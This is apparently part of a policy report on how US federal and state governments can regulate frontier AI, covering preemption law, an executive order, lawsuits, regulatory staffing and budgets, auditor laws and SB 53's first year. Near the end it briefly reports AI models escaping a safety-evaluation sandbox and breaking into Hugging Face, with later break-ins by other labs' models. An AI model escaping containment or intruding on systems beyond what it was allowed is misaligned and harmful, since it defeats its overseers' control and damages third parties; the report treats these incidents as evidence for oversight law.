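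Field preemption applies when federal regulation of a subject is so complete that states may not add any rules, even ones that agree with it. The Supreme Court showed how to determine what a federal field covers in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). Two utilities had sued California because it would not approve new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of the waste permanently.

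The utilities argued that Congress had taken over nuclear regulation. The Court agreed that the federal government occupied the field of radiation safety, apart from limited powers Congress had given back to the states. A state ban based on safety would therefore have been invalid. But states had always decided whether they needed a power plant and what it should cost, and Congress had left them that role. California said its concern was economic, since a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down and leave customers paying for it. The Court accepted that explanation and did not look for a hidden safety motive.

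The utilities also argued that the moratorium conflicted with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's continued licensing of plants. The Court answered that a federal licence meant a plant was safe enough to build, and that a state could still find it a bad investment. It also found that the moratorium did not obstruct the federal goal of promoting nuclear power, because Congress had not meant to promote it regardless of other concerns. The Court therefore upheld California's moratorium.

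No federal statute yet regulates catastrophic risk from frontier models, so SB 53 does not enter a field that federal law already occupies. If Congress created a full licensing system for frontier safety, courts could find that federal law occupied the field even without a preemption clause. SB 53 would then be at risk of preemption because its stated purpose is safety. A state could still limit how much electricity a data centre uses, or decide which models its own agencies buy. State liability might survive too. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), a year after the nuclear decision, the Court let a jury award punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination, although the state could not have regulated radiation safety directly. Congress can avoid years of argument over these boundaries by defining them in the statute.

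### Why a bare ban is legally doubtful

In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. If the moratorium had passed, it would have faced a constitutional problem, because it blocked state laws without offering federal rules to replace them.

*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) limits how Congress may preempt state law. A 1992 federal law prohibited states from authorizing sports betting. New Jersey repealed parts of its own ban, and the sports leagues sued. The Supreme Court struck down the federal law because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not order a state legislature to pass laws or refrain from passing them. The leagues argued that the federal law was ordinary preemption, but the Court held that a preemption law must regulate private actors, and this one was only a command to the states.

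Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme for the private actors involved. *Murphy* itself contains a counterargument. The Court said the airline law was valid, despite being phrased as an order to states, because it gave airlines a federal right to set fares and routes subject only to federal limits. Congress could try to give developers a similar right to build models free of state regulation. It is unsettled whether such a right would be enough without accompanying federal duties. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids the issue because it would impose duties on developers.

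The same principle limits how Congress can use state agencies. Congress cannot order California's emergency office to collect incident reports for the federal government, but it can pay the state to do so or let the state volunteer.

### Executive Order 14365

President Trump tried to restrain state AI laws without waiting for Congress. The order he signed on 11 December 2025, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), argues that state regulation creates 50 different regimes, pushes ideological bias into models and sometimes reaches beyond state borders. It gives jobs to four parts of the government:

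- The Justice Department must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must identify "onerous" state laws and make the states that have them ineligible for some broadband funding.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, must explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

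The order also calls for a legislative proposal, which must leave alone state laws on child safety, most rules on data centres, and states' own use of AI. The Justice Department created the task force in January to argue that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, are overridden by existing federal regulations, or are otherwise unlawful.

Part of the administration's position is reasonable, because a president may tell the Justice Department which lawsuits to bring, and a judge still decides whether the state law is valid. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said the order would provide the tools to push back against the most onerous state rules. But a lawsuit needs a legal ground. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) points out that Congress itself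 displaced state rules on airlines and car emissions, and that creating a task force does not change what any AI company must do. The argument that existing federal regulations override state law is particularly weak for frontier safety, because hardly any federal regulations cover it.

Alan Butler of EPIC goes further, writing four days after the order that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws or ban state AI regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast. He is correct about the order alone, which itself says the administration must act with Congress to obtain a national standard. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill to block the order and predicted that courts would strike it down.

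The funding condition could pressure states even without a court ruling. The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion. About half of it, $21 billion, remains after states planned their networks. New Hampshire received $18.6 million for construction and has nearly $200 million left for other uses (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). A state in that position could lose far more money than a small AI law is worth to it.

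Congress must also authorize a condition of this kind. The Supreme Court allows Congress to attach conditions to grants if it states them clearly, and the 2021 broadband law did not mention AI regulation. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit held that President Trump could not withhold grants from cities over their immigration policies without authority from Congress. The AI order applies its condition only as far as federal law allows.

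The condition has not yet had a real test. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026), the Commerce Department's broadband office had still not specified in September which states would lose access. The office had promised guidance by the end of the summer, but a bipartisan group of senators was still asking for it on 30 September. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including two Republicans, objected to the FCC plan.

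### The Colorado lawsuits

Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems became the first target. On 9 April 2026 xAI sued to block it before it took effect. The company argued that the law would force it to retrain or constrain its chatbot, Grok, to express Colorado's view of fairness. It also relied on the dormant Commerce Clause, because the law covered any system that affected even one Colorado resident, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). The complaint from xAI (2026) quotes Attorney General Phil Weiser, who had to defend the law, calling it "really problematic".

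The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional racial and gender disparities while exempting systems designed to increase diversity. The announced claim did not concern interstate commerce or preemption. A win on equal protection grounds would not affect SB 53, which has no similar provisions.

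No judge ruled on these claims. According to Bloomberg Law, a magistrate judge paused the case on 27 April in an order that protected companies from penalties until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request to block the law. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists what the legislature dropped, including the duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination, annual impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. From January 2027, developers must instead tell business customers about a system's uses, limits and training data. Those customers must notify people when the system influences an important decision, explain a bad outcome within 30 days, and offer human review where commercially reasonable.

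The administration can claim some credit for the result, but Colorado's leaders had wanted to change the law long before the lawsuit. The dispute may continue. Colorado adopted its final rules in late November, and Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) says xAI has 28 days from adoption, until around 18 December, to ask the court to block the new law. The attorney general cannot enforce the law until the court rules on such a request.

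In Minnesota, xAI challenged a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. On 4 September the court refused to block the ban, mainly because the company had waited three months to sue. The ruling offers little guidance because the court did not decide whether xAI's free-speech claim was likely to succeed. The company has appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). At the end of November, it was still an open question, according to Broadband Breakfast, whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress acted.

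### The FTC's proposed statement

On 1 July 2026 the FTC (2026) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on its interpretation of the law against deceptive practices. The FTC reasoned that consumers expect accurate answers from an AI system, so a company that secretly steers the answers towards an ideological goal may deceive them. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) extends this reasoning to companies that steer a model in order to obey a state law. A law like Colorado's would then be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with the federal scheme. At the end of November the statement was still a proposal.

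The law firm Steptoe notes that this is a conflict preemption argument. The proposal weakens it, because the FTC accepts that a company may be able to avoid deceiving customers by truthfully disclosing what its model aims to do. If disclosure is enough, a company could obey both the state and federal laws.

A regulation that a federal agency issues under powers from Congress can override a conflicting state rule, so EPIC's claim that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no authority to preempt state law is too broad. A policy statement is much weaker. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) preamble which claimed that federal approval of drug labels displaced state lawsuits. Unlike the FDA on that claim, the FTC has asked for comments, but it still describes its document as guidance. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) also objects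 on free-speech grounds that the FTC would be judging which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that companies might change lawful answers to avoid its attention.

The theory has little bearing on SB 53, which does not require changes to a model's answers. It could matter if a state required models to refuse certain questions about pathogens. A refusal withholds accurate information, but few customers would expect a chatbot to help them make a weapon, so it would be hard to call the refusal deceptive.

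### Treaties and international agreements

An American president can make several kinds of international commitment that differ in who must approve them and whether they can bind a company.

| Instrument | Approval in the United States | Effect on a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | President, with two-thirds of the senators present | Usually none until Congress passes a statute |
| Congressional-executive agreement | President, with majorities in both chambers | The statute that approves it can impose duties |
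| Sole executive agreement | President alone | Limited to powers the president already has |
| Political commitment | President or an agency | No legal force |

A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so 34 senators can block one when all 100 vote. Presidents therefore often prefer other kinds of international agreement, but these may not last. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, President Trump withdrew, President Biden rejoined, and President Trump withdrew again.

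Even a ratified treaty may have no effect in American courts. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to obey a judgment of the International Court of Justice, although the United States had promised in a treaty to comply. That promise was not enforceable without a federal statute, and a presidential memorandum could not replace the statute.

Once Congress passes such a statute, the statute overrides state law. A treaty can support federal legislation that Congress might otherwise lack the power to pass, as the Supreme Court held in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), a case about a treaty with Britain to protect migratory birds. Congress would rarely need this power for frontier AI, because its commerce power is already broad. A treaty also cannot remove constitutional rights, so a disclosure rule set by treaty would be subject to the First Amendment like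 any other disclosure rule.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed as a model, shows how long it can take to give international inspectors access to American sites. In 1998 the United States signed a protocol that gave the agency's inspectors more information and wider access to sites. The Senate consented in 2004. In 2006 Congress passed the statute that lets the government demand reports from American companies and admit inspectors, and the protocol took effect in 2009. The United States also kept the right to exclude activities that affected national security. An AI inspectorate would need a similar statute before it could enter a private laboratory in California, and the government would probably want a similar exclusion.

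Treaties that already cover AI leave the setting of safety rules to governments. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI lets each country decide whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or deal with those companies through other measures.

The European Union can make laws that bind companies directly because its members have given it that power. Its AI Act applies to companies, including American developers that offer models in Europe, without 27 separate national statutes. No global body has this power, and governments would have to agree to give it to one.

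## Which bodies have the staff, money and access to regulate

A government can have the legal power to regulate frontier developers and still employ nobody who understands their models. Regulatory capacity is the staff, money, information and powers that a body needs to write rules and enforce them. An adviser can check it with five questions:

- Technical staff: how many people could test a frontier model themselves, or notice that a company's own test was poor?
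- Budget: how much money does the body have, and who can cut it?
- Unreleased models: can it examine a model before customers get it?
- Classified threat information: do its staff hold security clearances, and do intelligence agencies share what they know?
- Power to compel answers: can it punish a company that refuses to hand over documents?

The table describes each body as of late 2026, unless another date is shown. "Not found" marks a figure that a drafter should request from the body.

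| Body | Technical staff | Yearly budget | Unreleased models | Classified threat information | Power to compel answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI office | First full-time hire in September 2026; total not found | $10.4 million | Risk summaries only | Only what federal agencies share | Yes, with the attorney general |
| California's emergency office and attorney general | Not found | Not found | Risk summaries only | Only what federal agencies share | Yes, through the attorney general |
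| CAISI | Under a third of the UK institute's total staff (July 2026) | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | If the company agrees | Yes, with other federal agencies | No |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff of all kinds (2025) | Not found | Can demand access | Depends on member states | Yes, with fines |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 (2025) | About $80–90 million | If the company agrees | Yes, with intelligence agencies | No |

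CAISI and the UK institute have the staff to test models, but companies can refuse them access. New York and California can demand documents, but their statutes don't give officials a right to test models. The EU AI Office has the widest legal powers of the five bodies, although its staff total includes lawyers and policy officials who do no testing.

New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, is still being set up. Its first full-time hire is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company, according to Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Department employees who know cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and the state promised more full-time staff within months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers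 Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The budget figure covers computer systems as well as staff and comes from a single Ukrainian news report, Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*.

DIGIT can get technical help from a new centre at Binghamton University, which has $55 million in donations and capital. The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems and help review developers' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. But the RAISE Act does not require developers to give the centre their models. The attorney general has also created a unit to lead enforcement of the act, PYMNTS's *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight* reports.

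California has no equivalent office. An early version of SB 1047, which was later vetoed, would have created a Frontier Model Division. SB 53 instead sends incident reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, whose main work is preparing for fires, floods and earthquakes. The office can receive reports without much expertise, but it would need a great deal to judge whether a developer has understood its own incident. A drafter should find out who in the office would do this.

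### The pay gap

In 2024 Ball and Rozenshtein asked how California, with a $60 billion deficit and state pay scales, could recruit people to oversee such complex technology. The deficit is the weaker objection, since an office the size of New York's would cost about one six-thousandth of that sum. Pay is a real obstacle, but the federal government faces it too. Ordinary federal salaries top out a little below $200,000. In 2025 leading laboratories advertised base salaries above $300,000 for research engineers, plus shares that could be worth more. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

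CAISI has nonetheless hired experienced AI researchers. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington and identified its head of AI safety as Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. People with his experience will sometimes accept lower pay for interesting work and early access to models. A state compliance office that doesn't work with models has less to offer them.

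A special pay scale would narrow the gap. The June 2026 House draft would have let the Commerce Department pay CAISI's experts up to the vice president's salary, about $290,000. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) also proposed removing the limit of 15 on the technical experts CAISI's parent agency may hire under a special authority. The UK institute already pays well above normal civil service rates, and in 2025 it advertised senior technical posts at up to about £145,000. These salaries could compete with the lower end of base pay at laboratories, but not with the shares laboratories also offer.

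Governments can also borrow staff from industry. Kratsios wants experts to join CAISI for "tours of duty" and then return to industry. They would bring current knowledge of how AI labs work, but an engineer who hopes to rejoin OpenAI next year has a reason to go easy on it. The rules could bar temporary staff from work on a past or likely future employer and require them to give up any shares in that company. Senators have proposed a similar check in a bill that would expand federal authority to hire AI experts and require audits of temporary fellows, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

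### Charging the industry

New York will charge large developers assessments, much as its financial regulator already charges banks and insurers. The House draft would have allowed CAISI to charge both large developers and the auditors it licensed, up to the cost of the work. Fees make a regulator less dependent on annual budgets but can make it dependent on the companies it regulates. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the US Office of Thrift Supervision drew 12% to 15% of its revenue from one lender, Washington Mutual, and failed to stop the lending that ruined the company. American lenders could partly choose their regulator by choosing a type of charter, so the office had reason to keep Washington Mutual happy.

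A compulsory fee would stop frontier developers from switching regulators in this way, but there are so few of them that each would pay a large share. If six companies split a $100 million budget equally, each would owe nearly $17 million. That is about 0.03% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but more than 3% for one that has just passed the $500 million threshold. A fee proportional to revenue would avoid that problem. The regulator should also be able to maintain its budget for a year or two if a large payer stops developing frontier models.

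### Private auditors

Licensed private auditors can pay market salaries and pass the cost to developers, so a government can get expert scrutiny without hiring every expert. But an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has an interest in a favourable report. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000, and collapsed the following year. In response, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect the auditors.

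An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the payment arrangement matters. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true level was above it. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, accurate auditors also earned more. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories cut their pollution.

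A legislature could copy most of this by having the regulator collect the audit fee and choose the auditor. Repeat checks would be harder to do on an AI model than on a chimney, because two competent teams can disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Assigning auditors at random also achieves less if only two or three firms qualify.

The number of audit firms needed depends on what legislators ask them to do. Under the House draft, auditors would have checked whether a developer complied with the law and judged whether its safeguards were adequate. A large accounting firm could do much of the compliance work, such as confirming that the developer ran the tests it promised. Judging the safeguards requires people who can test models themselves, and few organizations outside the AI laboratories employ such people.

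If each of six developers needed ten such specialists for three months a year, together they would need the equivalent of 15 full-time people, which the country could probably supply. If five states each insisted on a separate audit, the number would rise to 75. A rule excluding anyone who had worked for the developer in the past two years would also shrink the supply, since developers train many of the best candidates. States can reduce the shortage by accepting one another's audits. Illinois's requirement does not begin until 2028, which gives new auditing firms some time to form.

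Auditors also need access, which a licence alone does not provide. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack got limited access to company information and only a few days to work. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) quotes him in support of a bill that would make developers submit to state-licensed examiners. Snyder is an advocate, but his complaint shows why a statute should specify which records and models the auditor may see, for how long, and what happens if the company refuses.

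Somebody must still supervise the auditors. The House draft would have had CAISI set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, review their findings and suspend those who failed. A regulator needs technical staff to tell a careful audit from a lenient one, so a government that licenses auditors needs fewer experts but still needs some.

### What $100 million would buy

The House draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029, ten times its current appropriation. An authorization only sets how much Congress may later provide. In June, the House science committee unanimously passed a narrower bill, H.R. 9363, with $20 million a year. FedScoop reports that Representative Obernolte offered an amendment to raise that to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer attributes the lower figure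 to House rules, which prevented the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

Few public figures exist for the cost of testing a single model, so the best comparison is with the UK institute's budget. Transformer put that budget at almost six times CAISI's $15 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of it. Both comparisons imply that the UK institute receives $80 million to $90 million a year. OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that the UK institute found and none from CAISI. CAISI's smaller budget is one likely explanation, though CAISI may also have found problems that the companies did not publish.

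On a rough estimate, computing makes up most of the cost of testing frontier models. If six developers each release three major models a year, and ten people test each model for eight weeks, the work takes about 31 full-time staff. At $400,000 each, including equipment and overheads, they cost about $12.5 million. If the computing for each model costs $1 million, the total is about $30 million, twice what CAISI has this year including the loan. If it costs $5 million, because testers must run many AI agents on long tasks, the total passes $100 million. Developers can reduce the cost by giving testers free use of their models, but that gives the developers some control over how much testing takes place.

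The $100 million would also have had to pay for supervising auditors and handling incident reports, which the UK institute does not do. On these assumptions, the $100 million would fund a serious testing programme at the lower computing cost and leave money for the other duties. The $20 million in H.R. 9363 would not cover even the tests.

### Risks that states are not cleared to know about

Ball and Rozenshtein also doubted that state legislators could weigh safety against national competitiveness without classified intelligence. If federal agencies knew that a terrorist group was using a particular kind of model to design a pathogen, a state unaware of the threat might set its rules too loosely. It could also order a halt without knowing that the military depended on the model.

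A state could not test alone whether a chatbot's answers would help someone build a nuclear weapon. US law restricts much information about nuclear weapons design, so an ordinary auditor cannot lawfully see the material needed to judge the answers. For this reason, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, to test its models.

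Most requirements in the state statutes don't depend on classified information. An official can see whether a company published its framework, an auditor can check whether the company followed it, and an emergency office can take a report of a stolen model without knowing which foreign government took it. Classified information becomes important when a regulator decides how dangerous a capability is or whether to stop a model. Lawmakers in California and New York now want to add those powers.

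Since 2010, a federal programme has let agencies give state and local officials security clearances and share threat information with them. New York's homeland security division, which WRFA reports is already helping to put the RAISE Act into effect, would be a natural channel for this information. But federal agencies decide what to share, and an administration that is suing states over AI laws may share little. A state that wants a halt power could require its officials to seek federal advice within a day or two, but let them act if none arrives.

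Companies may give federal testers less information if it could be used against them. The House draft would have barred federal and state governments from using information a company shared with CAISI under its testing and research duties to regulate the activity concerned. It would have let state attorneys general receive incident reports separately. This protection encourages candour, but it could also stop a regulator from acting on a tester's most alarming result. An exception for imminent danger would reduce that risk.

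### Who can interfere

CAISI's recent history shows that expertise does little to protect an agency from politics. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, dropping the word "safety" to mark a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. By November 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though the bills in Congress use the previous name.

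CAISI's leadership has changed even faster. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which suggests another risk of recruiting from the laboratories. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent agency now does both jobs. In June, CAISI stopped publishing its assessments of models. Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices.

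Critics fear that officials could soften CAISI's findings to suit the industry, while others told the AP that closer ties to the president might bring it more prominence and money. CAISI has had little influence without those ties. It appears to have tested at least one of Mythos and Fable days before the administration put export controls on both, but Transformer found that the decision came from a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders. If White House officials pay more attention to CAISI, Congress and the public will still need to see its findings to know whether anyone has changed them.

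A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish, but it alone would not protect the director or guarantee the budget. The House draft would have ended CAISI's legal mandate after three years, which would have made it harder to recruit people who want a long career there. Congress could give the director a fixed term and require CAISI to publish test results within a set time, with secrets removed.

The UK institute has no statute of its own either. In 2025 ministers replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" and narrowed its work towards crime and national security. It has more influence than CAISI, partly because its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, but a new prime minister could end that arrangement. The EU AI Office has a firmer legal basis, but it is part of the European Commission, which also negotiates trade with Washington and may hesitate to fine an American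 developer during a tariff dispute.

Voters in New York and California elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so if a governor denied the AI office staff, the attorney general could still investigate and sue. CAISI has no such safeguard. It may soon matter in California, where Governor Newsom, who signed SB 53, leaves office in January 2027.

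## Setting the rules through a state agency

California, New York and Illinois assigned their frontier safety laws to existing departments. California legislators had proposed a separate regulator in SB 1047 and another in an early draft of a later bill, but neither proposal became law.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Early versions would have set up a Frontier Model Division, a state office to collect developers' safety certifications, issue guidance and charge fees. In August, after Anthropic and others objected, Wiener replaced it with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The board would have approved regulations on which models the law covered and what auditors had to check. Developers would have sent incident reports to the attorney general.

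The California Legislature's *SB 1047* went well beyond disclosure. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, and from 2026 it would have required them to hire an outside auditor every year.

Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued in his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same computing threshold and differs from the vetoed bill far more in its duties than in its coverage.

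Between the two bills, Newsom took advice from an expert group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) endorsed no particular bill and called its approach "trust but verify". Companies would choose their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise, and government would get the means to check their claims. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the dilemma behind this approach, which is that a government may lock in rules that do not work if it acts early and may leave the public exposed if it waits. They see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for better rules later.

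SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, objected that California would have to enforce it through press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

Part of the weakness came from late concessions. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, and let companies withhold from the public their risk assessments of models used internally. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that this change narrowed the duty to report hacking to cases of physical harm.

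### The three statutes compared

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final, amended version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed in July with an act that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes as substantially modelled on the other two.

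| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models available in New York | Same thresholds |
| Main duties of large developers | Framework, model reports, summaries of risk from internal use | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement and fees | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit |
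| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Receiving agency | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Rule-making power | Narrow: may recognize equivalent federal reporting rules | May write rules to implement the act | Not found |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Separate cap for repeat violations |
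| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 |

All three laws leave out companies that only use someone else's model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) states that, under New York's law, a business that licenses a model or builds an application on it is not a frontier developer.

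Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws amount to a single national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a "de facto national compliance standard" because developers will offer the same models in those states and everywhere else. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine has the better case for most of the paperwork, because a developer can write one framework and one report on each new model and publish them for all three states.

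State rules differ more on incident reports. Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that it lost control of a model and that someone was injured as a result. It must report the incident to New York and Illinois by 4 March and to California by 16 March. If the injury pointed to an imminent risk of death or serious harm, California would require the developer to warn a public safety authority within 24 hours. The developer would probably send all three states the same document within three days, so California's longer deadline would not help it.

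Illinois's audit requirement is the largest substantive difference among the state laws, but New York could create others before the first audits are due. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, New York's office may adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the act. A form or definition that matches California's today might therefore not match in 2028.

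### The California auditor laws

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about the people who check AI companies. Neither requires a company to submit to a check.

SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an independent verification organization (IVO) and how it can lose that status. An applicant must show that it has competent staff and propose its own benchmarks and methods. The statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, lets the company being assessed pay the IVO at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Companies are not legally required to use an IVO, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the bill, calls the system voluntary. If someone sues an AI company for harm, a completed audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

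An earlier, more ambitious draft would have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission to publish two sets of criteria, one for complying with state law and a higher one for safety beyond what the law requires, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted version leaves much of that work to auditors and private standards bodies.

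AB 1405 covers ordinary AI auditors as well as IVOs. From 1 January 2029, auditors must join a state registry before they can sell audits of the controls an AI company needs to comply with California law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* bars auditors from reviewing their own work and from assigning anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months. The auditor gives the company a report, which must list what the auditor could not examine, but the law does not require either of them to publish it or send it to the state. Illinois's act does include rules on publishing audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

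The limits on auditors joining companies they audit became looser as AB 1405 passed through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted text applies only while they take part in the audit, so an auditor could start negotiating a job with the company as soon as their work on the audit ends.

Conflicts of interest from free computing may be harder to police than those from pay. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI to investigate OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on McNerney's website. METR used a model from the same family as those that carried out the attack. SB 813 tells the agency to consider whether an IVO has any "operational dependence" on the company it assesses. The agency will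 have to decide whether free credits count and, if they do, who else will pay for the computing.

### SB 53's first eleven months

SB 53 has required large developers to publish frameworks since January. Each developer posts its own, and the law creates no central register. Anthropic published one in December 2025, before the law took effect. Mission Local reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee and wrote AB 1405, nevertheless said at a hearing on 10 August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Anyone can check whether a framework exists, but checking whether a company's staff follow it requires access to the company.

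It can be hard to prove that a company broke a rule it wrote itself, even when its conduct is public. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. California could reduce such disputes by requiring companies to state precisely which test results trigger which safeguards.

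The most important evidence on incident reporting is OpenAI's report of the Hugging Face attack, which SB 53 did not require. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The models had escaped from a safety evaluation, and the law's clause on deceptive models excludes evaluations designed to provoke deception. SB 53 also did not cover later disclosures of break-ins by Anthropic and Meta models.

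Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Even if nobody had been hurt, the bill would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including one in which a model acted without a user's request. OpenAI could still have argued that breaking into one company did not make a mass-casualty event more likely, so Wiener's claim is plausible but not certain.

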